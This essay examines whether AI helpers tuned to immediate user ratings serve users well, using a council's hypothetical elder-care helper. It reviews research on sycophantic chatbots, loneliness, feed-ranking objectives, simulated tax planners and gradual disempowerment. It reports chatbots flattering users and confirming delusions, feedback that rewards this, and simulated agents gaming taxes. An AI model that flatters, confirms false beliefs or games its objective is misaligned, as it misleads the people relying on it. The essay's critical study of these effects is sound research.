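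The experiment assigned chatbots at random, so it shows that they caused these differences and rules out the possibility that lonely or stubborn people chose the flattering one. But it compared approval with disapproval. It had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the critical chatbot may have produced part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint adds that the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using imaginary cases in which readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effect on feeling right was larger in those experiments, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. All three experiments measured what people felt and intended straight afterwards, and none checked whether they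 later made up with the other person.

People preferred the reply that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, which is worrying for the council because its raters would probably do the same. Labelling replies as AI-written wouldn't help much, because sycophantic replies influenced people just as strongly when the researchers said an AI had written them. A flat, machine-like tone made no difference to people's judgements either.

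### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation might not matter to someone whose friends will argue with her the next day. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot at all. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations about their own lives, on topics where they had done, or were considering, something that might be unwise. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had the model go over its replies a second time and remove any remaining approving language. Including a neutral chatbot makes this a cleaner comparison than the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

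The sycophantic chatbot did better on nearly everything that a rating at the end of a conversation would capture. People felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. The results outside the conversations were different:

| Compared with the neutral chatbot | Difference | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
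| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |

The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among people. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.20 means that a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one. Still, it appeared after only three weeks with a chatbot that kept no memory between conversations, while Joan's helper would keep its memory of her for ten years.

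People in the sycophantic group saw others just as much as before but enjoyed it less. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because participants came to judge other people against the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them ($d = 0.18$). The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on satisfaction, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbot but not how understood each person felt.

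The trial does not show whether any chatbot is better than none, because the researchers tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks but the group without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and end. The key comparison is therefore between two kinds of AI. The sycophantic chatbot also affected people's general mood no differently from the neutral or challenging one, so if the council cared only about residents' mood after three weeks, it would have no reason to object to flattery.

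When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This complicates the case for letting residents choose their helper's manner. It doesn't show that people would knowingly choose flattery, though, since nobody had told them how it might affect their time with friends. A fairer test would tell people about this first and then let them choose.

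### Loneliness at night and in the morning

Comfort that doesn't last can still be worth having. In the Harvard podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes research in which people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. The relief was gone by the next day, but it came back with each conversation over a week, and the loneliest people gained most. De Freitas thinks this is worth celebrating, because other technologies haven't been shown to relieve loneliness.

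A painkiller has still worked if Joan's hip hurts again in the morning, and in the months after a funeral, an hour's relief may be all that anyone can offer. But to Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain who spoke on the same podcast, a product sounds addictive if it makes lonely people feel better for an evening and leaves them just as lonely the next morning, especially if the company selling it gains from each return visit.

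Repeated relief is compatible with both views. Suppose Joan's loneliness is 6 out of 10 before her evening conversation, 4 after it and 6 again by morning. If the helper did nothing else, she would gain a few easier hours each day. But if she were also slowly losing touch with her friends, her morning level might rise by 0.1 a month and reach 7.2 after a year. The conversation would still lower it by two points, to 5.2, so comparing her feelings before and after each conversation would show a benefit every evening. To tell the two cases apart, the council would have to ask residents how they feel in the morning and compare their answers with those of similar people who have no helper.

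De Freitas distinguishes what the technology can do from the apps that companies build with it. He would like apps that also encourage people to go out, talk to others and practise social skills. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts that a chatbot can help when someone has nobody to call, but worries that it removes useful friction, since a friend sometimes has to tell us to get out of bed or apologise. In her studies, people valued the same words more when they believed a person had written them. She thinks this is because human sympathy takes time and effort, so it also shows the person might be there next time.

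There is also evidence that chatbots can help when they aim at more than an evening's relief. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found better mood and less loneliness in the short term, as well as research in which chatbots designed for psychological support had good outcomes. A therapeutic chatbot can teach Joan something she can use without it, such as how to get through the hour before bed. Its success depends on how she is doing later, which gives its designers a reason to check. Good results from such a product are encouraging about what AI can do, but they don't support using the nine o'clock rating as a target.

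### Whether lonely people simply talk to chatbots more

Heavy users of chatbots are often lonelier than light users. This could mean that chatbots make people lonely, that lonely people turn to chatbots, or both.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, who asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. However, the trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused both changes.

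People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage was breaking up that month might have talked more and become lonelier without the chatbot causing either. Older participants were more likely to end up emotionally dependent, which matters for a woman of 78, but this finding was exploratory and the participants' average age was 40.

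The comparisons between chatbots are also less secure than they look. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent talking, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness than text, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 4. But the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. At six minutes a day, a text user was therefore keener than most text users, while an engaging-voice user was about average. Adjusting for time compares these different kinds of people and loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The trial's clearest causal result is that an engaging voice makes people talk for longer. A company that earns money from use could exploit this whether or not the extra use benefits anyone.

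In a study without random assignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also shared their chats. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively and among those who disclosed more about themselves. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. In the survey, though, more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

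Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the result on disclosure as striking because opening up to other people usually has the opposite effect. It reports that Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack". The headline suggests a possible cause, but the study, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, says that its data can't establish one. The effect could also run the other way, since people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and someone in despair has more to disclose.

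Such a survey could make a helpful chatbot look harmful. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 are lonely and have a well-being of 3, while the other 800 have a well-being of 5. A companion chatbot raises the well-being of everyone who uses it by 0.3, and 100 of the lonely people use it but only 50 of the others do. Users then average about 3.97 and non-users about 4.76, so users look 0.8 points worse off even though the chatbot has helped all of them.

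Zhang and colleagues try to control for such differences, but the result depends on which variables they include. When they add the size of people's social networks and leave out how intensively they use chatbots, the coefficient for companionship shrinks from −0.48 to −0.22. They also find no sign that chatbot companionship makes up for having few friends, since people with small networks had lower well-being whether or not they used chatbots this way. That counts against the hope that a helper could replace Joan's friends, but it doesn't show that the helper would drive them away.

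### Training on what people say later

If immediate approval is the problem, designers could train on judgements people make later. Four days after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would carry much more weight. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports how a model trained this way behaved.

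Ibrahim and colleagues' trial suggests that waiting to ask people may not be enough. After three weeks, people still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and they felt it understood them better than they had at the start. A developer who asked then how satisfied they were with the chatbot would still have rewarded flattery. The downside appeared only when the researchers asked about their time with other people. So what the council asks Joan may matter as much as when it asks.

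It could ask Joan about a particular piece of advice once she knows how things turned out, such as whether she is glad she sent the angry letter. Her judgement would be better informed than any in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where people rated the advice before the other person could respond. But Joan sees only the results of what she did. If the helper persuades her that she owes her sister no apology and the sisters drift apart, she may still think the advice was right, because she never learns how her sister would have taken an apology.

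Later answers are also hard to use in training. A thumbs-up rates one reply, but a question asked after a month covers about 750 replies if the helper gives each resident 25 a day. Suppose that a single reply changes a resident's answer a month later by 0.01 points on average, and that residents' answers typically differ by 2 points. The council would need about 627,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the city has only 400,000. If the council gave each resident one style of helper for the whole month, the effects might add up to 0.2 points, and about 1,570 people per group would be enough.

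Later judgements are thus better suited to choosing between whole versions of a helper than to scoring each reply. The council could train several versions with different weights on the thumbs signal, check how residents were doing after some months, and use the results to set $w$. It would get these results only perhaps a few times a year. *Position* urges caution about training on later judgements, and Ibrahim and colleagues' findings also support that caution, since a later judgement can still favour flattery.

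### What a long trial would need

Ruan and colleagues observe that relatively little research has yet studied the effects of using chatbots, as opposed to how one chatbot compares with another. A decisive trial would need a group without an AI helper and would have to last long enough for friendships to change, probably at least a year.

The council can't install helpers for 400,000 residents on the same day, so it could run a randomized trial by drawing lots to decide who gets one first and comparing those residents with the ones still waiting. Everyone in both groups would want a helper, so the comparison would be much less distorted by lonely people being more likely to seek one out. The council would need to record whether those waiting used another chatbot in the meantime.

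A trial of the helper should compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, including people who barely used it. To learn whether heavy use does harm, the trial could randomly offer some residents 15 minutes with the helper each evening and others as long as they like. Comparing those two groups would show the effect of unlimited access and avoid the problem in Fang and colleagues' trial, which comes from comparing people who happened to talk for different lengths of time.

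As in the trial of stronger optimisation, independent assessors would judge the results. They could ask residents at random times of day, including mornings, how lonely they felt and how many people they had seen. With Joan's permission, they could also ask her sister, who might notice before Joan did that Joan had become less patient with her. At the end of the year, residents who volunteered could go without the helper for a fortnight. If they rang friends and managed well, the comfort would have left them able to cope without the helper, but if they were miserable and had nobody to ring, it would look more like dependence.

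A trial of one helper would still not show whether the evening rating is a fair proxy. The council would need to test several versions that differ in how readily they agree, how warmly they speak and how often they suggest going out. It would then compare each version's effect on the evening rating with its effect on residents' lives a year later. If the versions that raised ratings most also did residents the most good, the rating would be a reasonable target among helpers of those kinds. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, agreement affected ratings and outcomes in opposite directions, at least when the outcome was satisfaction with other people. Warmth or practical help might still affect both in the same direction.

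Detecting differences of 0.2 points would require 1,570 people in each group, or about 11,000 volunteers across six versions of the helper and a waiting group. Finding out whether an effect differs by that much between lonely residents and everyone else would take four times as many, or about 44,000. Keeping them enrolled would be difficult. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of those with a chatbot did not complete all twelve sessions in three weeks. If people left a longer trial at that rate, about 5% would remain after a year, and those who found the helper most comforting might be the most likely to stay.

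## What happens when one objective is applied to a whole population?

The council's trial would compare residents who have a helper with residents still waiting for one, so it would miss any harm that reaches both groups. Suppose that having a helper raises a resident's well-being by 0.2 points. Residents with helpers also go to the lunch clubs less often, so the clubs get worse and some close. By the time everyone has a helper, this costs each resident 0.3 points. If $t$ is 1 for a resident with a helper and 0 for one without, and $T$ is the share of the city that has one, each resident's well-being changes by

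$$0.2t - 0.3T.$$

The trial compares people with different $t$ at the same $T$, so it always measures a gain of 0.2 points. But once the whole city has helpers, everyone is 0.1 points worse off than before the helpers arrived.

Ruan and colleagues describe AI as a layer that scales whatever objective people build into it, and they worry that small errors in an objective could become large distortions across society. But a system with millions of users can also do harm for reasons other than scale. The objective might be bad even for a single user, or the company might profit from the harm and choose not to fix it. The remedy depends on the cause. A designer can rewrite a bad objective, a regulator can change what a company gains from the harm, and a city can limit the effects of scale by not putting the same system in every home.

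The longest record comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees.

### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's News Feed, where users spend most of their time on the site. In a post that Fortune (2018) quoted, he said his product teams would stop focusing on relevant content and instead help people have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

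Internal documents later showed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Wall Street Journal).

Facebook then had to turn "meaningful" into numbers, and CNN Business reports that it put together the first version in just over a month. An internal system gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook arranged the feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

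Suppose a photograph of a new grandchild gets 60 likes and 4 significant comments. Before any multipliers, it scores $60 + 4 \times 30 = 180$ points. A post insulting the next town gets 5 likes and starts a quarrel with 40 significant comments, which gives it 1,205 points. If hostile comments count as much as kind ones, a quarrel scores far higher than a photograph that people simply enjoy.

Facebook got some of what it wanted. People spent less time on the site, the fall in comments slowed, and posts from close friends proved more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own researchers were hearing similar things from politicians.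 In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had pushed its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions.

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They traced part of the problem to one term in the ranking formula, which promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, giving this term less weight for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The team wanted to extend it to other subjects, but according to a colleague's memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test and would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, as the formula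 measured them. In 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

The test on civic and health posts is the best evidence that the objective caused some of the harm, because Facebook changed one term of it while the company's owner, revenue and size stayed the same. Facebook's business interest helps explain why the fix went no further. By 2020, Zuckerberg was also protecting a score that was supposed to represent people's well-being, after his staff had told him it measured well-being poorly. Scale matters most for the political parties, because rewriting a party's message may be worthwhile when the same formula ranks the feeds of a whole electorate, but not to suit one voter's feed.

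Facebook disputes much of this. It told CNN Business that the new formula was not a "sea change", since the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. A spokesperson told Fox Business that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). This is a fair objection to blaming the formula for political division in general. The Polish figure is also only a party's own estimate. If Facebook had introduced the formula country by country in a random order, researchers could have checked whether parties became more negative soon after it reached their country.

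### Angrier feeds and unchanged opinions

Twitter, now called X, also ranked posts by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a post. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited this ranking with 806 users. For each user they collected the ten tweets that the ranking put first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged the tweets, mixed together in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers typically spread:

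| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics | −0.18 |

Users preferred the political tweets they would have seen without the ranking to the ones it chose. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the objective was failing individual users by their own account, regardless of its effect on the public as a whole.

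An obvious fix is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with roughly twenty tweets per user, and the feeds became less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If that held for a whole platform, people could be more satisfied with their feeds and hear less from those who disagree with them. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this, so a designer may be able to keep the benefit by adding a term to the objective for the effect on other people.

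The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and lasting opinions are much harder to change. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 American election that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their polarisation and political knowledge had not changed significantly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that changed which YouTube videos people watched. They found only minimal shifts in attitude but did not test long exposure.

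Switching off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events, while the views of those who switched the other way did not change. The researchers argue that the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they leave it. So if switching off a ranking changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the ranking never had an effect. But neither switch changed people's party loyalty, hostility to the other party or well-being, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that the ranking makes people hate one another.

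Changing how social media feeds rank posts seems to reduce political polarization a little. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some alternatives promoted posts that supporters of both parties were likely to value, and one added reliable news. The alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-degree reduction in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024),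 a ten-day experiment on 1,256 X users. The alternatives didn't improve well-being, and people who used them reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms.

The same experiment gives some evidence about the business interest. With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. A company that wanted only to keep people on X would have had no reason to reject these rankings. The drop on Facebook is small for a user but could matter to a company that sells the attention of nearly three billion people.

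All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone, so, like the council's trial, they can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking also changes what people post, and those posts reach even users with chronological feeds. This could explain why Facebook's staff blamed reshares for the angrier tone, while an experiment that reduced reshares in individual users' feeds found no effect on their polarisation. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to post differently. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

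A platform could test it by changing the ranking for whole regions, chosen at random, and recording what people there post as well as what they think. The council could do the same by giving helpers to everyone in 20 of 40 districts, each with 10,000 people. If the districts' average well-being typically differs by about 0.1 points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 points between the two groups. That is just sensitive enough to detect the loss of 0.1 points that the ordinary trial would have shown as a gain.

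### Taxes in a toy economy

A recommender system influences people, but an AI system could also set the rules people live under. Simulations of AI rule-setting are useful because no company profits from the outcome, so any harm must come from the objective or from how a population responds to it.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built an economy in which four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is divided equally among the workers. The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable because every new tax changes what the workers are trying to do. The researchers therefore phased in the penalty for working, then the taxes, and let the workers practise under random tax rates before the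 planner began to optimise them.

The planner had one of two objectives. The first was the workers' average utility, weighted by the inverse of their income, so that someone who earns 10 coins counts ten times as much as someone who earns 100. The second was equality multiplied by productivity. The researchers compared the planner's taxes with those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In an economy where everyone makes a single decision, the two sets of taxes were very similar. In the more complex economy with four workers, the planner scored 8% higher than the formula on the first objective and 12% higher on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

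Much of the advantage came from people's effects on one another. Saez's formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax. A standard calculation from the simulated workers' records gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best when the researchers set the estimate to about 3. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, he bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less even though their incomes never reached his bracket. The standard calculation treats each worker's response as independent of everyone else's, just as the council's trial ignores how one resident's absence affects another's lunch club.

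The workers also learned to game the planner's taxes by alternating between low and high incomes. The planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, with lower rates on either side. Suppose, to simplify, that the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 a year, or 128 in total. If he earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next, he pays $4 + 76 = 80$ on the same total income. Gaming reduced the value of the planner's taxes, but they still achieved higher welfare than the older alternatives.

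How tax policies rank also depends on the objective. Saez's taxes always scored higher than a version of the American federal system on weighted utility, but the federal system often scored higher on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that these rankings assume people do nothing outside the model. Real taxpayers can emigrate or hide income. A policy can score well because the objective or the model leaves out how people would react, as with the simulated pandemic restrictions that larger agents imposed early.

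Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real public policy, and that they cannot explain the planner's tax schedules intuitively. A later paper on the same framework, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declines to endorse its learned policies for real use.

Researchers have since used language models as the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems in simulation. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to play both the planner and up to 100 workers, whose incomes and backgrounds were drawn from American census data. The planner did much better when it waited longer between tax changes, reaching 90% of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 128 steps, compared with 62% with 8 steps. When the tax years were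 too short, the planner evaluated each tax before the workers had finished adjusting to it. A council that retuned its helper every month could make the same mistake, because friendships and lunch clubs take longer than that to respond.

In one version, a language model played the workers, in roles such as entrepreneur or teacher, and they voted each year on whether to keep or replace the planner. Karten and colleagues report that this raised welfare further. Voting is attractive because people can use it to express complaints that the objective omits. The experiment shows that a language model can find good taxes for simulated people, but not whether real people would be better off.

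### One conversation in 1,300

Chatbots already have as many users as some social networks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, give them value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript usually doesn't show what the person believed or did afterwards.

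One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. A conversation is graded severe for false beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. This happened most often through flattery, when users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and they built further beliefs on it.

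About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, for example being in an acute crisis. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and of having taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. The researchers think these last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

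For a service with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000$$

conversations a day with severe potential for false beliefs, and about 300,000 with severely vulnerable people. In the council's city, one conversation per resident per day would produce about 304 of the first kind. The true number could be much higher, because the study found at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development. Joan's helper has no software to write.

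A rate as low as 0.076% is sensitive to grading mistakes. If the grader wrongly marked just 5 harmless conversations in 10,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two thirds of that rate. The grader was within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, which supports the broad pattern but doesn't rule out errors of that size. The first stage also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the estimate.

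The count also doesn't show who is affected. If the council's 304 conversations a day were spread evenly across the city's residents, each would have almost three every ten years. If they all involved the same 1% of residents, each of those 4,000 people would have one about every 13 days. The second case would be much worse if repeated distortions compound, as Sharma and colleagues expect. They analysed single conversations, so they can't tell the two cases apart.

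Operating at a large scale doesn't by itself make a system worse than what it replaces. Human friends also confirm one another's suspicions, and 100 million conversations between friends might produce more than 76,000 bad ones, though the study didn't measure that rate. A single model has an advantage because its developer can correct it for everyone at once, but a bad update also reaches everyone.

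There is better evidence against the objective. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding such conversations. Even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Among conversations where users had left feedback, those with this potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models, the users or the people choosing to leave feedback had changed.

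A developer could test the objective directly by training two models that differ only in whether they are trained on users' ratings, then comparing these rates. Evidence about the business interest would have to come from comparing different companies. If services that earn money from the time people spend on them had higher rates than flat-fee services with similar users, the way they earn money would be a likelier cause.

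### Institutions that need people less

Every AI system in a city could work as intended, and people could still lose control of how the city runs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe this way, without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. As AI gets better at work and at making culture, people lose their places in the economy and other institutions. They then lose influence over those institutions, which become less likely to serve them.

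The council's officials listen to residents partly because the council depends on people. Volunteers run the lunch clubs, carers can refuse a bad instruction, and the staff who answer the phones hear what is going wrong. Suppose that each year the council hands a tenth of the decisions people still make to AI systems, because they are cheaper and usually just as good. After ten years, people would make $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the decisions they make now, and after twenty years about 12%. No single year's change would look like a takeover, and a council that refused to make it might have to explain its higher costs.

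Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI alone. If those teams are faster but express values their human members don't hold, important work could move away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it. In its example, AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy then lies outside the AI systems, in making sure people's needs are still met.

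The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) questions the assumption in such scenarios that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because people who lose their incomes buy less, and they can also strike, protest and vote for governments that would slow AI down. Defenders can answer that some of this leverage disappears as people become less necessary, since a strike matters little if AI does the work. But votes don't weaken in the same way, so defenders also have to explain why elections would fail to correct the loss of power. Much depends on when people notice, since residents who object when people still make 80% of the council's decisions have far more leverage than those who object at 12%.

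Facebook's history supports both sides. Political parties changed their tone, and by their own account some of their policies, to suit a ranking formula that nobody had designed for politics. This happened without any machine seeking power. But Facebook's staff documented the problem, users complained, and within about three years the company was testing giving comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts. This record makes the early steps of the argument credible, but it falls far short of showing that they lead to catastrophe.

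The argument would be easier to test if researchers measured how well institutions respond to people. They could count how often a resident's complaint changes a decision in councils that automated their services early, and compare this with similar councils that automated later. If the share of complaints that changed a decision fell from 20% to 15%, about 900 complaints from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The same records could help separate the possible causes. If public bodies with no competitors became unresponsive as quickly as private companies, commercial pressure would be a less likely explanation. If councils that used five differently designed systems did no better than councils that used one, the harm would probably not come from sharing a single objective.
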